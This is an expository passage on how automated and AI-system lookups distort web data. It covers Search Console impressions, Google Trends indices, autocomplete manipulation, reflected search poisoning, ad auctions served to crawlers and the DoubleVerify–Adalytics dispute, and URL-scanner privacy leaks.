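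A single fragment can also influence what a site owner writes. Someone in a conversation about newsletter tools apparently asked "what about resend?", naming an email service, and then clicked on Mohanadasan's post about newsletter costs. He takes the query, which had one impression, as a sign that readers want a comparison with Resend, and he recommends adding one.

Microsoft now deliberately shows site owners some of the searches behind AI answers. Bing Webmaster Tools, its counterpart to Search Console, was the first such service to report these "grounding queries", according to Seer Interactive's *Seer's AI "Need-To-Knows" for June 2026* (2026). Google added a separate report on AI features two days later but left out the queries, so site owners look for them in Search Console's ordinary performance report.

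### The 100-results setting and inflated impressions

Automated searches can distort Search Console's figures even when the queries disclose nothing private. Companies use programs called rank trackers to check repeatedly where their sites appear in Google's results. Until September 2025, a program could add "num=100" to the address of a search and receive 100 results on one page instead of the usual 10. Google generally counts an impression for every result on the page, so one request could add 100 impressions even though no person saw the results.

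Suppose one of the clinic's pages ranks third for "lithium side effects" and gets 100 impressions a month from people. Another ranks 47th for "lithium", too low for anyone to scroll to, but five rank trackers check that search every day and add 150 impressions over 30 days. The clinic's report shows 250 impressions at an average position of 29.4, which is (100 × 3 + 150 × 47) divided by 250. If the trackers stop, impressions fall by 60% to 100 and the average position looks far better at 3, even though both pages rank where they did before and patients' searches haven't changed.

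Something similar happened when Google stopped honouring the &num=100 setting. *Google Removes &num=100 Parameter* (Gargula, 2025) dates the change to 12–14 September, while *What Google's Removal of "&num=100" Means for Your Brand* (Ghergich, 2025) dates it to 8–10 September. Google later confirmed that it doesn't officially support the setting (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Console Impressions Drop Impact With Google Blocking Bots*, 2025), which leaves open whether it meant to obstruct scrapers.

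Tyler Gargula, a technical specialist at the marketing agency LOCOMOTIVE, then compared the figures for 319 properties, Google's term for the sites or parts of sites that an owner registers. He found that impressions fell at 87.7% of the properties and that 77.6% appeared for fewer different queries (Search Engine Land, *77% of sites lost keyword visibility after Google removed num=100*). Sites appeared on the third results page or beyond for fewer queries, and on the first page for more.

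Search Console data is private to each site, so Gargula could study only properties whose data he could obtain, and they may not be typical. His percentages also show what share of sites lost impressions, not how much they lost. Still, if nothing had changed, roughly as many sites would probably have risen as fallen. Spicy Web, an Australian agency, reports that total impressions halved overnight at some properties.

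A real loss of visibility could also have reduced impressions, but it should have reduced clicks too, and Ghergich found that clicks stayed relatively flat. Charts from Noble Studios, another agency, show impressions dropping in banking, travel and e-commerce while the average position held steady or improved. The drop was most visible in desktop searches, the type that Spicy Web says most rank trackers use. Automated searches are therefore the best explanation for the sudden fall.

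Before the change, search marketers worried about the "crocodile mouth", a chart on which impressions rise while clicks fall. Manić suspected that OpenAI's scraping contributed to it. Google's AI Overviews could produce a similar gap, because someone who finds the answer on the results page has less reason to click. The fall in September suggests that automated searches accounted for part of the gap at many sites, but it can't show how many of those searches came from AI companies and how many from rank trackers.

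Later figures were less consistent. Practitioners quoted in Briefly's *Google Search Console Average Impression Jump After Num 100 Change* reported that impressions at some sites had almost returned to their old level. One attributed this to the shopping season around Black Friday, but also noticed that the average position got worse on days when impressions jumped. Programs reading far down the results would explain that pattern at least as well as shoppers would. Another practitioner said that the original drop mainly affected sites ranking for terms popular with users of search-marketing tools.

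Google's change made deep automated searches take more requests, but they still add impressions. A rank tracker can request ten pages of ten results, which may add the same 100 impressions as before. An AI system that scrapes only the first page adds about ten. Site owners see all of these in the same column as impressions from searches by people.

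## Search volume, autocomplete and web pages made from queries

Search Console gives site owners figures for searches in which their own pages appeared. Google also publishes figures on searches in general through Google Trends, a free website that shows how interest in a search term has changed since 2004. Queries can therefore change numbers that journalists, marketers and investors read. They can also change the autocomplete suggestions other people see, and on some websites the words of a query can become the title of a page.

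### How Google Trends makes its index

According to Google's *FAQ about Google Trends data*, Trends uses a sample of searches because Google handles billions a day, too many to process quickly. Google anonymizes the sample and sorts it by topic. It then divides the number of searches for a term by the number of all searches in the same place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100.

deHaan, Lawrence and Litjens (2024), in *Measuring Investor Attention Using Google Search*, write this as a formula. For a term in a given week, it amounts to:

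index = 100 × (the term's share of all searches that week ÷ its highest weekly share in the period shown)

A score of 100 marks the week in which the term had its largest share of searches, and 50 marks a week with half that share. The index doesn't measure the number of searches, so a village and a city can have the same score even if the city's residents made a thousand times as many. The score also depends on the period charted. A week that scores 100 on a one-year chart may score 20 on a ten-year chart that includes a bigger peak.

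Google Trends shows terms that very few people search for as 0. Google also removes repeated searches by the same person within a short time, and queries with apostrophes or other special characters. To protect privacy, it adds small random fluctuations, and it warns that an isolated spike in a rare term may be just this noise. One person's unusual query should therefore be invisible in Trends, even if a site's owner can read it in Search Console.

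Trends also lists the terms that people most often search for in the same session as a given term, according to *Google Trends Understanding the Data*, a Google News Initiative lesson for journalists. If many sessions include one query about lithium and another about ibuprofen, Trends can publicly list the two together, even though neither query mentions both drugs.

### Why extra queries move a rare term most

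A number of added queries that would go unnoticed for a common search term can look like a surge of interest in a rarer one. For example, Caterpillar, a maker of construction machinery, is abbreviated "CAT" on the stock exchange. DeHaan and colleagues estimated that investors made about 71,447 Google searches a month for "CAT" and 107,716 for "CAT stock". Investors accounted for only 6% of all searches for "CAT", since most people who type it want something else, but 83% of searches for "CAT stock". These figures imply totals of about 1.19 million searches a month for "CAT" and 130,000 for "CAT stock".

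Suppose these totals stay the same all year, and a third query, "CAT dividend history", gets 2,000 searches a month (an invented figure). Then, in December, programs send each of the three queries an extra 13,000 times.

| Search | Usual searches a month | Increase in December | Index in December | Index in every other month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 1,190,000 | 1% | 100 | 99 |
| CAT stock | 130,000 | 10% | 100 | 91 |
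| CAT dividend history | 2,000 | 650% | 100 | 13 |

Without the extra queries, all three charts would be flat lines at 100. With them, the chart for "CAT" hardly changes. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, recommend ignoring differences of a single point, because Google rounds the scores to whole numbers. But interest in Caterpillar's dividends seems to surge in December. The scores for the earlier months fall from 100 to 13 because Google measures every month against the highest one, even though nobody searched differently in those months.

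Sampling makes figures for rare terms even less reliable. If Google sampled 1% of searches (it doesn't publish the figure), a month with 2,000 searches for a term would contribute about 20 to the sample, and chance would typically change that number by four or five. For "CAT", the sample would contain about 11,900 searches, and chance would typically change that number by only about 1%.

The calculation assumes that Google counts all 13,000 queries. It probably wouldn't if one machine sent the same words again and again. It's less clear what Google would do if thousands of people asked an AI system about the same news story. People word a question in many ways, but the AI system may turn their questions into the same query, which would concentrate the searches on one phrase. Google doesn't explain in its FAQ how it recognises repeated searches by "the same person" when many users' queries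 come from one company's data centres.

Before Google Trends existed, Yahoo's Overture ran a public tool that showed how often people searched for a phrase. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives 5 SEO Insights On Google Trends*, some search marketers inflated the counts for rare phrases by searching for them thousands of times, so that competitors would waste effort on attracting readers who didn't exist.

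### Whether an AI system's queries count

Google has changed its description of how it treats automated searches. In an older version of the FAQ, it warned that Trends can reflect automated searches and attempts to spam its results. It said it might leave such searches in the data even after detecting them, because removing them would show the senders that it had identified them. The senders could then adapt, making it harder to keep their activity out of other Google products where accurate data matters more. In the newer version, Google says it filters out the vast majority of irregular activity and retains such activity only in rare cases, for the same reason. Neither version gives a number, so outsiders can't tell how much of a chart comes from automated searches.

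Google does exclude its own products' searches from the index, so the internal searches that AI Mode and AI Overviews run to prepare an answer don't inflate it, even if one question triggers several.

Other companies' AI systems may reach a search engine through a paid interface (an API). Google doesn't state in the FAQ whether Trends includes these queries. It describes the data as searches that "people make on Google", which suggests that it leaves them out, but the phrase is too vague to rely on. Packer argues that searches through an API stay out of Search Console, but this may not hold for Trends, which is a separate product with different filters. If an AI company instead scrapes the ordinary results page, Google may remove its queries as automated or may fail to recognise them.

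### Investors and search volume

Distorted search counts matter more if people use them to make decisions. *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2010) helped make search volume a standard measure in financial research. The researchers collected weekly Trends data for the tickers of 3,606 American companies from January 2004 to June 2008. For each company, they compared the current week's searches with the median of the previous eight weeks on a logarithmic scale.

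Over the two weeks after a rise in searches, a company's shares outperformed those of similar companies by more than 0.3 percentage points. The gain had almost disappeared by the end of the year. Da and colleagues relied on Barber and Odean's earlier explanation that private investors choose among thousands of shares when buying, and tend to pick ones that have caught their attention, but can usually sell only shares they already own. More attention therefore leads to more buying and a temporary rise in price. The effect was stronger for shares that private investors traded more.

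On this account, people become interested in a company, and some of them search for it and buy its shares. The searches themselves don't move the price. An AI system that sends the same query has no money to invest, so its searches would raise the index without adding any buyers. Those searches could affect the price only if traders watched the index and acted on it.

The Trends data also had gaps. Of 834,627 weekly observations, only 468,413 had a score above zero, because Google returns 0 for tickers that people rarely search for. Da and colleagues argue that these gaps bias the results against their finding, since the price effect tends to be stronger among small companies, which are the most likely to be missing.

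deHaan and colleagues later tested whether ticker searches measure investors' attention at all. They used 2.7 billion visits to websites that followed Google searches for the tickers of large American companies in 2016 and 2017. On average, 69% of ticker searches led to websites unrelated to investing. Even for four-letter tickers that aren't common words or brands, the figure was 47%. Da and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and repeated their analysis without obviously ambiguous tickers such as "BABY", which left their results intact. But deHaan and colleagues found that guessing which tickers are ambiguous removes only some of the error.

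The error also differed systematically between companies, which can create false findings. In one simulation, deHaan and colleagues doubled investors' searches for every company on a randomly chosen day. In 71% of trials, a standard test wrongly showed a significantly larger rise for big companies. Searches for the ticker with the word "stock" worked much better, with only about 20% coming from people who weren't investing. At least 100 published studies had used the ticker alone. Searches made for other purposes can easily mislead people who rely on the index, though the criticism doesn't refute the price effect that Da and colleagues reported. An AI system that searches for "CAT stock" to answer a schoolchild's question would add to the problem, because a researcher would mistake the query for an investor's.

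Preis, Moat and Stanley (2013), in *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends*, tested whether search volume for 98 terms, mostly related to finance, could have guided trades in the whole market from 2004 to 2011. Their rule compared each week's searches for a term with the average of the preceding weeks. An imaginary investor then bet for one week that the Dow Jones index of American shares would fall if searches had risen, or rise if they had fallen. The idea was that worried investors look for information before they sell.

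With the term "debt" and a three-week average, the rule would have earned 326% before trading fees, compared with 16% for buying the index and holding it. But an investor in 2004 wouldn't have known to choose "debt", which performed best of the 98 terms. Preis and colleagues noted its obvious connection to the recent financial crisis, which happened during the period they tested.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed showed how much that choice matters by applying a similar rule to the names of 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games. They scored each term by its t-statistic, which measures how far its average return is from zero relative to the uncertainty in that average. About one in 20 useless terms will score above 1.95 or below −1.95 by luck, which would be about five of the original study's 98 terms if all of them were useless. Newspapers wrote about "debt", which had scored 2.3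 in that study, but not about "color", which had scored 2.2. In the new test, "bone cancer" scored 2.4 and the arcade game "Moon Patrol" scored 2.7.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed also objected that Preis and colleagues hadn't set aside a later period to test the rule on. In their own more careful simulation, none of the word lists, including the financial one, predicted the market significantly. They still concluded that Trends contains some predictive information, because other search terms, applied to suitable investments, produced a profit. For details they referred readers to an internal report by Encelade Capital, a firm Challet was affiliated with, so this part of their evidence is hard to check.

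Later results don't settle the dispute. In 2014 Preis, Moat and colleagues grouped thousands of words by topic and found that rises in searches about business and politics had preceded falls in share prices between 2004 and 2012. University of Warwick's *Google searches hold key to future market crashes* reports that the link had weakened in recent years, possibly because automated trading programs had begun to use internet data. Chester Curme, who led the study, told Scientific American that such an effect shrinks once people know about it. But a pattern that arose by chance would fade too, so the weakening isn't good evidence that traders were using it. The investment blog Alpha Architect (2014) quoted a paper that found about as much predictive information in past prices as in Trends. *Investor Sentiment and Stock Returns During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reviews studies that predict markets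 from Trends and describes their conclusions as inconsistent.

There is better evidence that professionals are interested in the data than that it is valuable. Warwick Business School's *Tobias Preis finds out if Google can predict the stock market* reports that the 2013 study was part of a programme to anticipate important events from public data at IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. The rule for "debt" ignores the size of the change in searches, so if a trading program did follow it, a few extra queries could reverse a trade in a week when searches had barely changed. But Google's rounding would hide most such differences, and ordinary searches for the word would far outnumber the extra queries.

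### How past queries become suggestions

When someone starts typing in Google's search box, autocomplete suggests ways to finish the query. Google says these suggestions come from real searches. It chooses common and trending ones that fit the letters typed so far, the person's location and their previous searches, and it tries to filter out those that break its policies.

If enough people or programs search for a phrase, Google may suggest it to others who had something else in mind. Those who accept the suggestion send the same query, which can make the phrase look even more popular. Search marketers believe that suggestions influence users, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*. They advise site owners to create a page for each suggestion so that their sites appear in the results whichever one a user chooses. Queries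 can therefore lead to new web pages. Some companies also pay workers to search for particular phrases to push an unflattering suggestion down the list.

The most detailed measurements of such manipulation are now years old. Wang, Mi and colleagues collected 114 million pairs of a search phrase and a suggestion from Google, Bing and Yahoo between February and May 2017 for *Game of Missuggestions*, a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2018. In one example, Google's suggestion for "online backup free download" included "strongvault", a program that installed adware.

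Wang and colleagues had no access to the search engines' query logs, so they looked for signs of manipulation in the wording of the suggestions. Their software first picked out suggestions that didn't fit the meaning of the original phrase or that named an oddly specific product, which left about a million pairs of phrase and suggestion. It then ran those searches and examined the results, since someone who can fake many queries will find it harder to create many relevant pages. The researchers checked 1,000 pairs by hand and agreed with the software on about 95% of them. But they too had to infer manipulation from the suggestions and search results, so their check doesn't prove that anyone sent fake queries.

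The software classed 0.48% of Google's suggestions as manipulated, compared with 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's. On Google, manipulated suggestions lasted 34 days on average, and legitimate ones lasted 63 days. Both averages are probably too low, because the study ran for only three months and some suggestions would have lasted longer.

To test whether such services worked, Wang and colleagues paid one to promote a phrase of their own. Within a month, the phrase was the first suggestion. The website they had set up to observe the work received an average of 5.4 visits a day from Google, or about 160 in a month. There may have been more searches, since they could count only people who opened the site. A phrase with few competitors may therefore need only a few hundred queries to be suggested, though this was one purchase, and suggestions differ between places and users.

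We can't tell from the percentages how much manipulation gets past the search engines' filters today. It is also unclear what AI systems contribute by accident. Google says that Trends leaves out the internal searches of AI Mode and AI Overviews, but doesn't say in the FAQ whether autocomplete does too, or whether Trends or autocomplete uses queries from paid interfaces.

### Pages made from whatever someone typed

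Some websites build a page from whatever a visitor types into their search box. Suppose an AI system searches the clinic's website for "lithium pregnancy". It fetches an address that ends in "/search?q=lithium+pregnancy", and the server returns a page titled "Results for lithium pregnancy". The server builds that page automatically from the words in the address, and would do the same for any other words, even if it found no results.

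YouTube's search address contains the visitor's words, which then appear in the page title even if no videos match, according to *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2024). Wu, Xue and colleagues found that sites may also repeat the words in the search box, the visible text, or parts of the page that only programs read.

Usually the page leaves only a line in the site's access log. But if a search engine's crawler finds the address, it can fetch the page and add it to the engine's index. Strangers may then see the words in search results, under the clinic's name.

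The lookup alone isn't enough for this, because the crawler first has to find the address. It might find it if the clinic published links to recent searches, or if an AI system listed the results page among its sources and the person who asked posted the answer on a public website. If the query contained "lithium pregnancy" and a patient's name, the search engine could then show that query to anyone who searched for the name.

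Wu and colleagues studied people who do this deliberately to advertise illegal goods and services. The advertisers put their text into the search URLs of well-known sites and spread those URLs elsewhere on the web, where crawlers find them. They don't need to break into the sites, and the results benefit from the sites' good reputation. When the researchers searched Google for "USA diploma" in Chinese on 26 September 2023, all top 20 results were advertisements for fake certificates, on sites that included yahoo.com.

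In less than three months of searching, Wu and colleagues found about 11.9 million different advertising texts on Google, Bing and the Chinese search engines Baidu and Sogou. The advertisers used 60,638 legitimate websites, including 1,144 that belonged to government agencies. The advertisements also reached people who weren't looking for anything illegal. When the researchers searched Google for the names of 3,368 popular Chinese cities, 46% of the searches returned at least one of these advertisements in the first ten results.

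Search engines have indexed millions of pages of this kind, and the true totals are probably higher because the researchers could search only at a limited rate. Their software also removed ordinary search pages from the results, so the figures don't measure how often search engines index an innocent query.

Changing a Trends chart or an autocomplete list takes many queries, and Google tries to filter out repeated or automated ones. A page made from a query can become public after one lookup and one link. Site owners can reduce the risk by disallowing their search pages in robots.txt, and search engines can leave such pages out of their results. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to all four search engines, but only Bing had given a concrete response by the time they published. They found far fewer of the advertisements on Bing in November 2023 than a year earlier.

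## Advertisements sold to crawlers that only archive pages

Opening a web page can start an auction for the right to show the visitor an advertisement. If an AI system opens the page in a full browser, several companies may receive data about the visit, and one of them may pay to show the system an advertisement.

### How a page sells its ad space

Suppose a health magazine publishes an article on lithium with space for one ad, and a program opens it in a full browser. The browser runs the page's scripts. One of them contacts an ad exchange, a company that auctions publishers' ad space, and sends it details of the page and the browser. The exchange puts these into a bid request and sends it to several buying platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers. The platforms typically have a fraction of a second to respond.

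The exchange then returns the code for the winning ad. The browser displays the ad and fetches a tracking address, which notifies the buying platform that its ad has won or appeared. The platform charges the advertiser for one impression, or one showing of the ad. Fielding's HTTP standard allows this kind of charge as a side effect of a safe request.

Many exchanges and buying platforms use OpenRTB, a format from the advertising standards group IAB Tech Lab. These are the main fields of a bid request, though many are optional:

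| Field | Contents | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| id | a label for this auction | a random string |
| imp | the ad spaces for sale, with their size, format and minimum price | one banner, at least $1.00 per thousand impressions |
| site | the site's name, the page's address and often its subject | the lithium article |
| device | the user-agent string, IP address, language and approximate location | a Chrome browser in a data centre |
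| user | identifiers by which a bidder can recognise a returning browser | empty, because the browser has no history |
| at | the type of auction | first-price |
| tmax | the time allowed for bids, in milliseconds | 200 |
| regs | privacy laws that apply to the visitor | none |

Every platform that receives the request can read these fields, even if it loses the auction or never bids. A data centre's IP address doesn't identify the person who asked the AI system about lithium. But if the system controls a browser on that person's own computer, the request may include their IP address and identifiers from their earlier browsing, along with the address of an article about a psychiatric drug.

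Advertisers usually bid a price per thousand impressions. Suppose an insurer bids $4.00, a pharmacy chain $2.50 and a games company $0.80. The games company's bid is below the magazine's minimum, and the insurer wins. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so this impression costs the insurer 0.4 cents. In a second-price auction it would pay roughly what the pharmacy chain bid, or 0.25 cents. If the companies between the insurer and the magazine keep a quarter of the 0.4 cents, the magazine earns 0.3 cents.

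If an AI system opened 10,000 such pages, each with three ad spaces, advertisers would pay $120 at the first-price rate, unless somebody recognised the visits as automated and cancelled the charges.

### Which lookups start an auction

The auction on the magazine's page depends on a script, so a program that fetches only the text normally doesn't start one. On some sites, the server chooses an ad while building the page, and a text fetch can trigger this. Even then, the program usually won't load the tracking address that confirms the impression.

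Most paid search interfaces return their results as plain data, without ads, so reading them doesn't normally start an auction.

A full browser starts ad auctions even when it is headless, meaning that it runs without a screen, as on a server. According to *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* by DoubleVerify, which sells services that check whether ads reach real people, headless browsers trigger ad requests much as a person's browser does. An ad blocker can stop these requests, but it would also keep an archiving program from recording the page exactly as visitors see it.

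### Ads in the crawlers' records

*On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a March 2025 report by Adalytics, gives evidence that ads reach such programs. Adalytics, which competes with DoubleVerify, examined logs and invoices for large advertisers. These suggested that ad companies had billed these advertisers for impressions served to declared bots, which are programs that identify themselves in the user-agent string. Some of the advertisers were paying millions of dollars a year for technology to avoid bots.

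Adalytics then searched the records of three crawlers that were not run to earn money from ads. The records covered more than two million websites and over seven years.

HTTP Archive visits millions of sites a month from Google's data centres to document how people build web pages. Its user-agent string contains "PTST", which has been on IAB Tech Lab's list of known bots since 2013. URLScan, which opens suspicious pages on request, usually presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. The third crawler, which belongs to a company that Adalytics didn't name, visits about seven million sites a month and doesn't identify itself as a bot either.

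The crawlers save the network traffic as well as the page, so Adalytics could trace individual ads back through the auction. On 16 June 2023, for example, URLScan opened msn.com and received a recruiting ad for the US Navy. The saved bid response showed that the exchange Index Exchange and the buying platform The Trade Desk handled the sale. The browser then notified The Trade Desk that its bid had won. Adalytics decoded a string in that notice to "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance", which suggested that the Navy was paying to avoid bots such as URLScan's crawler.

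Adalytics also reported that Google Ad Manager, which publishers use to place ads on their pages, had handled millions of ad impressions shown to bots. One ad from healthcare.gov, the American government's health insurance site, appeared 41,141 times in HTTP Archive's records from 2022 to 2024. The five versions Adalytics counted add up to 138,979 impressions, all served to a crawler that had identified itself as a crawler.

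Integral Ad Science (IAS), another company that sells bot detection, offers publishers a tool that labels each visit as human or automated. In the samples that Adalytics examined, the tool labelled URLScan as human 77% of the time and HTTP Archive 16% of the time. During one URLScan visit to a Swiss news site, the tool returned 57 labels, 40 of them "bot" and 17 "human".

Correctly detecting a bot didn't always prevent ads from being shown to it. On another visit, the IAS tool identified URLScan as a bot on Tripadvisor's Singapore site, but the page still showed it an ad for Air New Zealand. Adalytics pointed out that a company further along the chain may ignore a correct warning or never receive it.

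Under OpenRTB's guidance, exchanges should recognise known bots by their user-agent strings and give them a blank response or an unpaid ad, and buying platforms should not bid. Some publishers block bots outright. When Adalytics set an ordinary browser to use HTTP Archive's user-agent string, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal blocked it, while The Washington Post showed it an ad for Google's AI system Gemini. The Arena Group, a publisher that blocks declared bots on several of its sites, told Adalytics that bots usually account for 25–30% of its visits. It said that showing them ads would bring in money in the short term but would betray its advertisers' trust.

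An AI system that identifies itself honestly is easier to exclude from ad auctions, but it may also lose access to the page. URLScan received a video ad on The Wall Street Journal's site in January 2024, presumably because its crawler looked like a person's browser.

Adalytics was careful not to claim that its records showed how many ads go to bots overall or which company was at fault. The press coverage was less cautious. The Wall Street Journal's article, "Efforts to Weed Out Fake Users for Online Advertisers Fall Short", stated that DoubleVerify regularly missed nonhuman traffic, according to a law professor's summary of the later court case (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor*). DoubleVerify says the newspaper later corrected one claim about it and added more of the company's side.

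### Whether anyone paid

DoubleVerify's main objection is that showing an ad to a bot doesn't mean the advertiser pays. Companies can filter out bots before the auction, which the industry calls pre-bid filtering, or remove the impressions from the bill afterwards. DoubleVerify says it removes them from the bill whenever pre-bid filtering fails or a client has turned it off. The Media Rating Council, which accredits companies that measure audiences, also objected that Adalytics had focused on pre-bid filtering when the industry standard relies on filtering after ads appear, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*.

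DoubleVerify checked the 115 examples in the Adalytics report against its own records. It found no sign that it had been measuring the ad in 62 of them, and another 10 were too old for it to have kept the data. It had identified the impressions in the remaining 43 as invalid after the ads appeared. Its claim to have caught every "eligible" impression covers 37% of the examples, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind it.

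DoubleVerify had a better argument about URLScan, which accounted for more than 90% of the examples. Adalytics had presented its report as an analysis of declared bots, but URLScan's chief executive told DoubleVerify that identifying itself as a bot "would defeat the purpose of the tool". The Navy ad therefore doesn't show that anyone missed a declared bot. The string about bot avoidance also doesn't prove that the Navy paid for protection, because DoubleVerify says the string belongs to the buying platform and appeared in at least one case where the advertiser hadn't turned the service on.

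These objections don't affect the healthcare.gov figures, which came from HTTP Archive. DoubleVerify says that in tests after the report, it detected all traffic from known bots, including those with HTTP Archive's label, but only after the ads had appeared. This result supports DoubleVerify's account of billing and confirms that declared bots can still receive ads.

Invalid traffic isn't always removed from the bill automatically, either. The industry distinguishes "general" invalid traffic, such as search crawlers, from "sophisticated" invalid traffic, which is harder to detect and often fraudulent. In Tushnet's summary, DoubleVerify removes the general kind from the billable count but only notifies customers about malicious traffic, so that they can ask the publisher for a refund. DoubleVerify writes that it often classes URLScan as sophisticated because URLScan hides what it is, so advertisers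 might have to request refunds for some of these harmless visits.

An ad buyer quoted in AdExchanger's *The Ad Industry’s Bot Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* wasn't sure how accurate DoubleVerify's billing corrections were, and noted that the company's defence assumes clients use both kinds of filtering. Shareholders have also sued DoubleVerify over alleged overbilling for declared bots (PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims*). Their complaint cites Adalytics and The Wall Street Journal, so it adds little independent evidence.

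DoubleVerify estimates that less than 0.3% of the impressions it evaluates may be general invalid traffic that gets past pre-bid filtering for technical reasons. That could be up to three million impressions per billion, and DoubleVerify evaluates billions of ad transactions a day. If its corrections work as described, advertisers probably don't pay for most of these impressions. Advertisers without such a service have to rely on their buying platform or exchange to remove the charges.

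### The lawsuit

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025 for defamation and false advertising, among other claims. Adalytics asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its report was protected speech and never stated that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for particular ads shown to bots.

On 27 April 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang, of the federal court in Maryland, let most of DoubleVerify's case against Adalytics continue. He gave weight to Adalytics' sentence about log files and invoices, which a reader could take to refer to DoubleVerify. He dismissed only the claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relations, which DoubleVerify may revise and refile.

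At this stage the judge had to accept DoubleVerify's factual allegations as true, so he did not decide whether its customers paid for bots. He doubted DoubleVerify's argument that the ads in the report may have come from customers who advertise without its pre-bid filter, because it hadn't alleged that any significant number of them do. To win on false advertising, DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics published the report to promote its own services.

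Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, has since bought DoubleVerify (afaqs!'s *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026)).

### Ads on search results pages

Unlike the banner on the magazine's page, search ads can be auctioned even if the program never runs a script, because the search operator chooses them on its own servers while it prepares the results. A program that loads Google's ordinary results page, as Packer and Manić believed OpenAI's software did, may therefore trigger an auction, which using a paid data interface would normally avoid.

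Advertisers usually pay for a search ad only if someone clicks on it. An AI system that reads the page without clicking costs them nothing directly, but it can affect later auctions. Google ranks search ads partly by the bid and partly by its estimate of how likely people are to click. When an ad appears and no one clicks, that is evidence that people don't want it.

Suppose that in a simplified auction, an online pharmacy bids $2.00 a click, and 50 of the 1,000 people who saw its ad clicked, a rate of 5%. Its ad is worth 10 cents per showing to the search operator ($2.00 × 5%). A rival with the same click rate bids $1.80, so its ad is worth 9 cents and ranks second. Then AI systems load the pharmacy's ad another 250 times without clicking. Its rate falls to 4% (50 ÷ 1,250) and its value to 8 cents, and the rival overtakes it. The pharmacy would have to bid more than $2.25 to regain first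 place, although people still click its ad at the same rate as before.

If both ads had appeared on the same 250 pages, both rates would have fallen equally and the order wouldn't have changed. Uneven exposure causes the harm, for example when AI systems send many queries that match only the pharmacy's ad. Google's real calculation also considers other factors, including the ad's position and relevance. Google counts impressions from robots as invalid traffic, so only robots that Google fails to recognise should distort the estimate.

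### AI systems among the bots

Adalytics' clients found in their logs that ads had been served to AI companies' crawlers, but Adalytics didn't publish a count. DoubleVerify reported that general invalid traffic was 86% higher in the second half of 2024 than a year earlier, and that in the last quarter it exceeded two billion ad requests in a month for the first time (Cyberbia's *DoubleVerify Highlights 86% Increase in Invalid Traffic Driven by AI Crawlers*). DoubleVerify linked the rise to AI crawlers and scrapers, but the total includes other bots and counts ad requests rather than paid ads.

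An ad request also doesn't establish that an AI model received the ad. An agent that works from screenshots receives the ad as part of the image, but one that reads text extracted from the page may not receive it, because ads often sit in a separate frame. The advertiser's records can show an impression in both cases. An agent may also click the ad because it seems useful for the task or because the agent mistakes it for an ordinary link. At $2.00, one click on the pharmacy's ad would cost as much as 500 of the magazine's impressions.

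The most recent large count of automated clicks, Spider Labs' *75.0% of Bot-Classified Ad Clicks Lacked Basic Browser Automation Signs* (2026), doesn't separate AI agents from other programs. The company, which sells protection against ad fraud, analysed 62.8 million paid clicks that its software had classed as bots between January and August 2026. Three-quarters of them lacked the basic signs that a program was controlling the browser, so the software relied on other clues, such as network activity and behaviour. Without the three largest accounts, the share was 67.6%.

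These percentages cover only clicks that Spider Labs had already identified as automated, and the company doesn't report how often it was wrong. Still, they suggest that a simple check for automation would miss most of those clicks. Agents that operate an ordinary browser may be just as hard for advertisers to spot, because Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven in the FP-Agent study.

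Spider Labs warns that advertising software also uses clicks to choose where to advertise next. If an agent researching lithium clicks the pharmacy's ad and the pharmacy's system counts the agent as a customer, the system may spend more on reaching similar visitors.

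## Lookups that make other machines fetch a page

An AI system can cause a visit to a website without connecting to the site itself. Link scanners, messaging apps and web archives open pages when somebody gives them a URL. The site's log then shows the service's network address, and a firewall that blocks the AI system from reaching the site doesn't prevent the visit.

### URL scanners

A URL scanner opens a link and reports whether the page looks dangerous. An AI system might use one to check the "reader=4471" link in the clinic's newsletter before opening it. URLScan, whose crawler received many of the ads in Adalytics' records, opens each submitted address in a headless Chrome browser, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The clinic's log would show a visit from URLScan's network, in a country the submitter can choose, with the patient's number still in the URL.

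Having URLScan fetch a page keeps the system from contacting a hostile site directly. But if the scan is public, anyone can find the full URL and a screenshot of the page through URLScan's search.

In 2022 the security firm Positive Security investigated how much private material had become public this way. The firm started after GitHub, which stores programmers' code, admitted that it had been automatically sending URLScan the addresses of websites that customers had published from private code collections. Those addresses included the collections' names. At the time, URLScan was running about 124,000 public scans a day, along with 76,000 "unlisted" scans, which only vetted researchers and companies could find, and 436,000 private ones.

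Positive Security searched URLScan's public scans and found many links that open a page for anyone who has them. SC Media's *Sensitive data exposed by URLScan security scanner* lists links to password resets, shared Google Drive files, DocuSign documents, Zoom invitations, PayPal invoices and Webex meeting recordings, among others.

Positive Security wanted to find out who was submitting the links to URLScan, so it emailed 23 people whose addresses appeared in scans that software had requested. Each email warned the recipient about the leak and ended with a link that nobody else received. URLScan received 9 of the 23 links, most of them immediately after the email went out, which suggests that security software was submitting every link in incoming mail. The next day, 12 of another 24 emails also led to public scans. Such a leak had already affected all these people, so the test doesn't measure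 how common the fault was among companies in general.

Companies use automation software to pass links from emails to a scanner. Whether a scan is public depends on the command, the settings of the connection to URLScan and the company's account settings, so a company can make a mistake in several places. After an employee's work contract leaked, one employer blamed a misconfigured setup that it was still developing. In May 2022, Palo Alto Networks fixed a bug in its software that had made scans public even when customers had chosen otherwise.

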